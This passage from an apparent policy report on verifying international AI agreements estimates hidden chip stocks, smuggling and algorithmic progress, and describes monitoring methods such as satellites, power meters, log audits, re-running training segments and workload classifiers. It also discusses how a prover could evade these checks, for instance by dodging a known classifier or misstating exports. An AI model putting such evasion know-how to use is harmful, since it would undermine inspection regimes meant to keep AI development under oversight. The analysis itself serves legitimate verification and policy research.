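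The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 5 hours could then be anywhere from 2.2 to 11.5 hours. The table gives the months until the system reaches a horizon of 167 hours.

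| Doubling time | If the true horizon is 11.5 hours | If it is 5 hours | If it is 2.2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 months | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 129 days | 16 | 21 | 27 |

Even this range is probably too narrow. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a working month is ten times that. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both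 are tenfold.

The horizon also depends heavily on the tasks. METR measured it on software and research work, as its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains, and abilities differ a lot between fields. Its November update included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are much shorter and growing more slowly. OpenAI's own figures partly support him. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably under four hours. A prover could pick the tasks that made its models look weakest, so the claim has to name the tasks.

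Naam's evidence would give the prover more time, but a hidden project could need much less time than the public trend implies. The trend comes from models that companies have released, and a state behind the leaders can skip part of it by stealing a model. If the prover stole one with a 12-hour horizon, it would immediately gain about five months at the four-month pace. Forecasts from public data can also be far off. One median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 on the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

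The state should therefore base the claim's expiry date on a pessimistic case. If the true horizon is 11.5 hours, the doubling time is 89 days and a hidden project moves 1.9 times as fast, the state could reach month-long tasks in about six months. A claim that expired after three months would leave the rival some time to investigate before then. The state could also deny a capability that is easier to measure, such as completing 16-hour tasks. A system with a 5-hour horizon is only 1.7 doublings from that, so the state might have to withdraw the claim within five to seven months, but the rival would have warning well before month-long tasks were possible.

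Other parts of the claim go out of date even if they stay true. A limit in FLOP means less each time someone finds a better algorithm. A limit on an index score means little unless it names the edition of the index. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record at 174, according to Bogaart and her co-authors. Epoch has since changed how it calculates uncertainty and compares models (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*) and may change it again, so two governments could interpret the same limit differently.

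The following declaration is an illustration. State A is imaginary, and the two sides would have to negotiate the numbers.

> On 1 January 2027, no public body, armed force, intelligence service or company under A's jurisdiction possesses an AI system that completes at least half of the tasks on the agreed list that take an expert 16 hours or more. This includes any stolen, copied or downloaded model and any combination of models and tools. None of these organisations has used more than 10^27 FLOP to build a model, counting every stage of training, the training of any earlier model it was built from, and computation on chips rented abroad. No training run that would exceed this limit is under way, and A will allow none to begin while this declaration is in force. For private companies, A relies on the attached audited reports, which its law requires from every company that owns or rents more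 than 5,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips). This declaration expires on 31 March 2027, and A will withdraw it at once if it learns that any part is untrue.

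## Accounting for computing power, declared and hidden

In the declaration above, State A denies that anyone under its jurisdiction has used more than 10^27 FLOP to build a model. To check this, a verifier must estimate how much computing the country could have done, based on how many AI chips it has and how long they have been running. Chips are the best starting point because, unlike weights or algorithms, they are bulky, and somebody had to make, sell, ship and power them. Most also belong to a few owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

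The verifier has to count the chips the state might have, search for any it left undeclared, and check what the declared ones have been used for.

### Counting the chips

The count works like a stocktake.

Chips the prover could be hiding = made at home + imported + smuggled in − declared − exported − scrapped

Chips that the prover's companies rent abroad belong in the count too, since State A's declaration covers them.

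Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, which for an H100 is 1,979 trillion. Counting chips without converting them would be badly misleading. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which equal about 224,000 H100s by this measure. But the H20 has very fast memory access, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. H100-equivalents are therefore better suited to limiting training than to limiting how many copies of a model a state can run.

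Subtracting the confirmed chips from the estimated total magnifies the relative error. Suppose the verifier estimates that 2 million H100-equivalents have entered a country, give or take 10%, and inspectors confirm 1.9 million at declared sites. That leaves an estimated 100,000 hidden, with an error of 200%, so the prover could be hiding anywhere from none to 300,000.

A dishonest prover would gain by overstating how many chips it had exported or scrapped, because both reduce the number it must still account for. The verifier would want the foreign buyer to confirm each export, and would want to see the scrapped chips and read their serial numbers. If an honest prover kept poor records, a chip its engineers threw away in 2023 would look the same on paper as one they hid.

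### How many chips China has

Aqib Zakaria published a detailed count for China in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. He added up every source of chips he could find.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
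| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria did not subtract chips that have burned out. He is confident that the total is right to within an order of magnitude but would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. In a companion article in ChinaTalk, his colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two compared their work only after they had finished. Corvino concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

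A verifier should compare estimates of how many chips a country has with estimates of how many its known workloads require. A large surplus could be used for secret work. The lack of a gap in China's case is only mildly reassuring, because either estimate could be off by a million chips or more.

A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. This would equal 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the officials were counting 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if they were counting 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast. Zakaria's figures imply about 1.8 million inside China, so the official number may be close to his or less than half of it. A formal declaration would have to specify which operations were counted and whether the total includes smuggled chips, which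 is also unclear.

The largest item in the table, the chips that Chinese companies rent, is also the most uncertain. Many of these chips are in datacentres that are run by American firms or use American chips. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. He wants the US government to make cloud companies identify their customers. If it did, an American verifier could reduce this uncertainty without any help from China.

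Zakaria thinks Chinese developers probably can't use these rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. A reader objected that delay should not be a barrier, and this seems right. The heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips in the same datacentre, and the engineers can send their instructions from another continent. The rented chips should therefore stay in the count.

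### Estimating the chips that smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total from both ends. At the supply end, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, which builds servers, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its datacentres than it had imported. Epoch reduced the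 total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

The scaling makes the result very uncertain. Suppose that 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators notice 80% of all smuggling, the true total is about 160,000, and if they notice 10%, it is 1.3 million. Epoch used a median detection rate of 25%, influenced by the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90% range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. The detection rate is an educated guess, and simulation does not make it more reliable.

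To make an estimate from the buyers' end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each generally selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips per year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the supply side. Averaging narrows the range, which may make the estimate look more certain than it is. Both simulations rely on press investigations, and Epoch acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both. Other estimates don't provide much independent support either. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024. Zakaria built his estimate on that one, and Epoch took much of its dealer model from it.

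A single case can change these estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro allegations became public. The Megaspeed case could lower Epoch's estimate. An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware (*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025) that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed repeatedly and found the chips where they were supposed to be. If that is right, Epoch's alleged total would fall by 39%. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is grounds for suspicion but does not show where the chips are.

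C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. That is half a percent of the amount prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. Comparing two countries' trade statistics catches much more, and is the source of the $3 billion estimate for smuggling through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The comparison shows that exports are missing from Malaysia's records, but not which chips were involved or who has them now.

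The prover could improve on all of this by asking chip owners what they hold. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so owners would not have to confess to a crime at home. But Washington could learn from their declarations which suppliers to shut down, so the prover would probably need an American promise not to use them for enforcement before owners would answer honestly.

### How accurate the count has to be

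The verifier can calculate the largest training run that a given number of hidden chips could carry out. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, though a training run might achieve 40% of that in practice.

FLOP = number of chips × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × seconds of running time

A 5% error in the count of China's chips could hide a secret project about the size of the one that produced a leading model of 2025. Over 100 days, one H100-equivalent performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If China has 2.8 million chips, 5% is 140,000 chips, which could perform 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If China's total is at the top of Zakaria's range, 5% is 240,000 chips, which could perform 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

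The table shows how many hidden chips would be enough for training runs of different sizes, and their share of China's estimated 2.8 million chips. To rule out a run, the verifier's chip count must have an error smaller than that share.

| Training run to rule out | If it takes 100 days | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 chips (1.0%) | 8,000 chips (0.3%) |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 146,000 chips (5.2%) | 40,000 chips (1.4%) |
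| 10^27 FLOP | 292,000 chips (10.4%) | 80,000 chips (2.9%) |

A secret project has no obvious reason to stop after 100 days, so the right-hand column is the safer guide. To support State A's limit of 10^27 FLOP in a country with China's stock, the count would have to be accurate to within about 3%, or 80,000 chips. To rule out a secret training run the size of Grok 4's, it would have to be accurate to within about 1.4%. Better algorithms would tighten these requirements.

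Public estimates are nowhere near this precise. Even the estimate for legal purchases, the category in which Zakaria has the most confidence, has a range of 175,000. The verifier would need manufacturers' records of individual chips. Nvidia has such records for most foreign chips. For Chinese chips, inspectors would have to see production figures at the factories, but they could cross-check those figures. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory. If Huawei depends on foreign memory to that extent, the memory makers' sales figures set a second limit on how many chips it could have produced.

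The required accuracy also rises with the number of chips a country has, because the same percentage error could conceal a larger project. If the United States has 72% of a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, it has roughly 14 million. A 3% error would be 420,000 chips, enough for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP, an American count would have to be accurate to within 0.6%. China has fewer chips, so its proof would be much easier than the one the United States would have to provide.

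### How much a covert project could keep

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI development and open their datacentres to each other's auditors. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in datacentres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would lead to the rest.

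The supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, expresses the estimate differently. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its side competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. AI Futures Project replied that this median does not yet account for the chance that the United States would detect the covert project.

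Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under audit. But the supplement gives a share of the world's compute, and China has only about a tenth of that. If China's share stayed the same, 1.4% of the world's compute would be 14% of China's, and the auditors could be sure of only 86%. The 98.5% figure also appears to correspond to the pessimistic end of the range. A government should check whether the figure refers to China's compute or the world's before relying on it.

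The median of 1.5 million applies to a much larger stock than today's, since it can be less than 1.4% of the world's compute only if the world has more than 107 million H100-equivalents, over five times the present total. The scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and its covert project has about 500,000. By the formula above, 500,000 chips could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Even a deal that works as hoped would leave enough hidden compute to exceed State A's limit.

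AI Futures Project is less worried than this suggests, because it compares the covert project with the legal ones. It estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, go six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Alexander reports its calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach that point. This would suit a rival that only wants to stay ahead, but it is less useful to one that wants to know whether a near-threshold capability exists at all, because a project can be far behind the leaders and still be close to AGI. AI Futures Project admits substantial uncertainty about covert projects and reports that members of its team had different intuitions.

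### Searching for undeclared sites

Once the verifier knows how many chips might be missing, it can look for places that could hold them. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI notes that a datacentre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 140,000 H100s in one place would need nearly 200 megawatts. A site of that size has its own substation, heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment. If training is spread over many small sites, the verifier can infer less from the size of each one.

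Analysts can use satellite photographs to watch a large datacentre go up over many months and estimate its capacity from the cooling and electrical equipment outside. The photographs don't show whether the building contains AI chips or ordinary servers. Infrared images can show that a building is running, and sometimes that it has started or stopped, because almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. But many factories are hot too, so heat alone doesn't identify a datacentre. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing.

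Outsiders can learn a good deal about a site once they know it exists. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Finding every site is much harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, compiled from public information, and estimates that it captures only 10–20% of what exists. Presumably most of the missing ones belonged to companies that weren't trying to hide them but never published the details. Intelligence agencies should do better because they have better images and can intercept communications, but none has published its success rate. Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that satellites would spot undeclared datacentres is therefore plausible for very large sites but untested for smaller ones.

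Power companies know which customers draw a large, steady load, and a building that uses 200 megawatts day and night with no visible product is worth inspecting. National statistics are too coarse to expose such a site, because 200 megawatts is about 0.02% of China's electricity use. The verifier would need records for individual sites, and these come from companies that the prover may control. Grid records also leave out sites that generate their own power. Meter readings can't separate AI from other uses of electricity, although readings taken every few seconds give more detail than a monthly bill.

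Some of the best records are held by foreign suppliers, outside the prover's control. Companies that sell chips, networking equipment, transformers and cooling systems know what they delivered and to whom, but they know less about what happened next. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the servers went to a company that could not have used them all and that most then continued to China through brokers. Epoch's list of alleged smuggling cases also includes a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips. The order was large enough to prompt a visit from Nvidia's staff, but they came to make sure that the equipment was properly installed, not to check who would use it.

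On-site inspectors can open a server, read the serial numbers and compare them with the manufacturer's list. This gives the strongest evidence of any method, but only about the places they visit. Inspectors also need the inspected state's permission and a right to visit suspicious sites at short notice, which armies and intelligence services will resist. Staff interviews and whistleblowers may point inspectors to a site that no sensor has found.

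*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists inspections of chip factories and location tracking for chips as two measures that would make the search easier in future. Inspectors at a factory can record every new chip before it leaves, so the verifier has to estimate only the older stock, which matters less as new chips replace it. With location tracking, a chip answers a coded signal from a server in a known place, and the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. This works only while the chip's key stays secret, and a location does not reveal what the chip is doing.

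### Checking what the declared chips did

A verifier that concentrates on hidden chips may overlook the bigger danger that the prover could run a secret project in a declared datacentre. If China declared 2.5 million H100-equivalents, those chips could perform 8.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than eight times State A's limit.

Every large datacentre keeps logs of which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long. The prover's own engineers produce these logs, so the verifier needs to test them against something else. It can begin by checking that the hours logged as working, idle or under repair add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. If the logs show 2.5 million chips idle for 10% of the time, and the chips were secretly working during that time, the prover gains as much computing as it would from 250,000 hidden chips. Power meters on the racks can expose this,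 because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

The verifier can test whether a logged job was what the prover claims by repeating part of it. During training, engineers regularly save a copy of the model's weights so that they can restart after a failure. The verifier chooses random segments of the training between one saved copy and the next. For each segment, it starts from the first copy, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the result with the second copy. If they differ, the record is false.

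As with a run split into small jobs, the chance that a random sample misses a forbidden run depends on the share of segments the verifier checks (f) and the number of segments in the run (k). It also depends on the chance that a check recognises a forbidden segment (d).

Chance of missing the run = (1 − f × d)^k

If the verifier checks 1% of all segments and each check is reliable, it has a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of missing a run of 300 forbidden segments. That chance rises to 22% if a check detects a forbidden segment only half the time, and to 74% if it detects one only a tenth of the time. The reliability of checks therefore matters as much as their frequency. With reliable checks, the verifier would have to examine 1.5% of the segments to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

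Repeating 1% of the work of 2.5 million chips would keep about 25,000 chips busy, enough for a large datacentre. Smaller segments would reduce the computing needed. The chance of detection depends on how many forbidden segments the verifier can expect to draw, and with an average of three, the verifier would miss them all about 5% of the time. If engineers saved copies ten times as often, the same run would have 3,000 segments instead of 300, and the verifier could check 0.1% of segments with the same chance of detection and a tenth of the computing. The prover would have to store ten times as many copies.

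The method works only if the prover fixes its records before it learns which segments the verifier will choose, which it could do with the digital seals in Harack's scheme. Two honest runs of the same segment may differ slightly, because chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors vary. The verifier has to accept these small differences without setting the tolerance so wide that a false record passes.

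The two sides also have to agree on whose machines will do the checking, since the prover could rig its own and the verifier could use its own to steal the model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, an American research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a design that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Network taps copy the data entering and leaving the prover's servers. A separate auditing environment repeats some of the work several times and compares the results, and both sides keep physical watch over the equipment. Only information that both sides have agreed to disclose leaves the auditing environment. MIRI would eventually replace the repeated work with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without showing the data, if these ever become practical for such large computations.

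A successful re-run proves that the record of a job is accurate, but the job may still be part of something forbidden. For example, if the record shows that a model answered a million questions, the verifier would still have to find out where the answers went to know whether the model was serving customers or helping to train its successor.

Workload classification is a cheaper way to look for suspicious jobs. Software tries to infer what a chip is doing from outward signs such as its power use and network traffic, without seeing the code or the data. Harack and colleagues warned that this is very difficult to do reliably. It also produces false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1% of innocent jobs, a country running 100,000 of them will set off 1,000 alarms, so no government should treat an alarm as proof.

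An unreliable classifier can still help a verifier choose which segments to re-run. Suppose that 300 of 30,000 segments are forbidden, and that the classifier flags 80% of the forbidden ones and 1% of the rest. It will flag 240 forbidden segments and 297 innocent ones. If the verifier re-runs six of the flagged segments, chosen at random, the chance that all six are innocent is about 3%. Without the classifier, the verifier would have to re-run 300 randomly chosen segments to do nearly as well. But a prover that knows how the classifier works may find a way to avoid being flagged, so the verifier should always check some unflagged segments as well.

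### Which tools are ready

A verifier could use several of these methods today: satellites, trade statistics, power meters, logs and serial-number inspections. The obstacles to combining them are mostly political. Engineers can already repeat a stretch of training when they have all the data and trust the machine.

Doing the same between hostile states is still a research problem. Harack and colleagues think that verifying AI work in datacentres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort and purpose-built hardware. *AI 2040* is more optimistic, with an estimate of one or two years, according to Alexander. Both forecasts assume that somebody funds the work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends that the American government and industry jointly develop prototypes, set up hardware for testing them and build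 one fully verifiable datacentre.

A simpler approach may be ready sooner. AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop a way to refit existing datacentres so that they can run models but not train them, and reports that parts of this are in progress. If this worked, a state could restrict most of its declared chips in this way, and the verifier would have far fewer jobs to classify or repeat. The state could still offer AI services to the public from those datacentres, but it could not train its next model there, which is a real sacrifice for a country trying to catch up.

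## Looking for unpublished algorithms and unreleased models

A chip count puts an upper limit on how many operations a secret project could perform, but a project with better methods gets more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress, because it comes from better data as well as better algorithms, and expresses it as a product.

Effective compute = efficiency factor × physical compute

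The factor is 1 for the verifier's standard method, such as the best one in the open literature. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient can build with 10^27 FLOP what everyone else would need 3 × 10^27 FLOP to build. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period, for a combined gain of nearly 500-fold.

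Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to protect from theft. They are just as hard for an inspector to find, because they are small and leave no building site or supplier's sales records to check.

### How quickly methods improve

A verifier can't observe secret gains directly, so it has to extrapolate from the progress of known models. The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things.

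The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper starts with a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and its amount of training data, then lets both count for more each year, as though the model and the dataset had grown. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any moment, which a co-author concedes in the Epoch AI article is clearly false. It therefore offers little reassurance to a verifier looking for one laboratory with secretly better methods.

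In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that a year of better methods improves leading models about as much as a sixfold increase in compute. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To measure the gain from compute alone, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. They attributed the rest of the leading models' progress, 0.297 points a year, to better methods. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

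Ho and his co-authors give a range of 1x to 50x because their value of 0.168 rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x. They are suspicious of the 20x result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest figures measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast later developers cut the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to find the least compute that had reached each level of ability by each date. That compute fell by a median of 16x a year across levels, and by 60x a year in an average whose weights the author chose by judgment. Unlike the 3x figure, these estimates include the training that follows pretraining. A commenter on the full post considered them too high, and the author's forecast for the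 following year was 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

Epoch AI's article reviews this literature and gives a best guess of 10x a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, but acknowledges that the guess might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who can see his company's unpublished methods.

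A hidden project with 80,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, according to the arithmetic in the previous section. The table shows how many chips the project would need to train an equally capable model in a year if its methods were one year ahead of the verifier's standard.

| Gain in one year | Basis | Chips needed | Share of China's estimated 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
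| 1x | Low end for Ho and colleagues | 80,000 | 2.9% |
| 3x | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 27,000 | 1.0% |
| 6x | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 13,000 | 0.5% |
| 16x | Catch-up, median | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 60x | Catch-up, weighted average | 1,300 | 0.05% |

A count accurate enough to rule out the project at the old efficiency would miss it at the new one. If efficiency improves 6x a year, the two sides would have to lower a limit of 10^27 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year to keep it equally strict. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that inspections must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand over time.

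The right row depends on which state is making the claim. A country behind the leaders can read their papers and train on their models' answers, so the catch-up figures are relevant if the fear is that it will reproduce today's best systems on a few hidden chips. A country trying to take the lead has to make its own discoveries, so 3x or 6x a year seems a better guide. The length of the lead matters as much as the rate. At 6x a year, keeping a method secret for three months reduces the number of chips the project needs by a factor of only 1.6, to about 51,000.

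### Whether a small laboratory could find the gains

If researchers needed a large datacentre to discover better algorithms, a verifier that monitored large datacentres would have some chance of detecting secret ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly published models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating the computing used in the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used one machine with eight older chips, which together had about 1% of the speed of eight H100s.

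Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable. Barnett's count does understate the compute that research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in larger models. He also finds that the amount of hardware used to develop innovations has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Even that is less than 0.04% of China's estimated stock, so no chip count could rule out research on that scale.

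*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) seems at first more encouraging for the verifier. The researchers removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and together they fell far short of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

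Gundlach and his co-authors then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 8x at one level of performance to 29x at a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives 352x. Developers gained another 3.7x by changing how they divided computing between model size and the amount of data, a gain that also appears mostly in large models. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the progress that the researchers could reconstruct.

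This suggests that a secret team with a few chips could have a great idea and see little benefit from it. The team might not recognise the idea's value, since a method that works well at scale can look ordinary in a small test. Scher adds that practitioners also report ideas that work in small experiments but fail in big ones. Either way, the team would eventually need a larger run, which is easier to detect.

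This finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the larger runs needed may still be small enough to hide. Gundlach and his co-authors use a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about 48 days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. A laboratory of the size that Barnett describes could therefore have reached the scale at which the transformer's advantage was 352-fold. Future breakthroughs may become apparent only in much bigger runs, but a hidden cluster of 13,000 chips would have ample capacity for those too.

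The study also extrapolates a long way. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets to which the results apply. The study stops at innovations from 2023 and leaves out better data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the measured progress. Developers can improve data through distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. A secret project could do this on a modest number of chips if it had access to a stronger model.

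Together, the two studies suggest that a verifier should assume a small hidden laboratory can invent new methods. The verifier is more likely to detect the project when the laboratory applies those methods to a large model, especially if the prover needs its declared datacentres to do so.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the company, says DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million hours on better chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse.

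The low cost attracted the most attention. heise online's *DeepSeek* explains that the company got its figure of $5.6 million by multiplying its chip-hours by a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the full cost of the model. The release of R1, a reasoning model built on V3, shocked financial markets in January 2025. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggests that American intelligence had not warned them.

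One explanation was that DeepSeek had better methods. V3 activates only a small part of its weights for each piece of text, does much of its arithmetic at low precision, and uses a new design that needs less memory. The other was that DeepSeek had more chips than anyone knew. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis believed the company had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation (*DeepSeek Debates*). About 10,000 of these were H100s and 10,000 were H800s, and DeepSeek shared the stock with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. SemiAnalysis put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion.

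These accounts do not contradict each other. DeepSeek described one training run, and SemiAnalysis described everything the company could use. A firm with 50,000 chips could train a model on 2,048 of them and use many of the rest for the experiments that made such an efficient run possible. Patel and his colleagues thought the efficiency was roughly in line with the ordinary pace of progress. They also thought some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, in which case part of the saving came from computing OpenAI had already done.

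New evidence about the run appeared in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which describes a way to infer hardware from a model's published weights. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers. Their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them, and traces of it survive training. The investigators searched for the chip and settings that would reproduce those traces, and their results matched the developer's public statement for all 24 models where they could compare the two.

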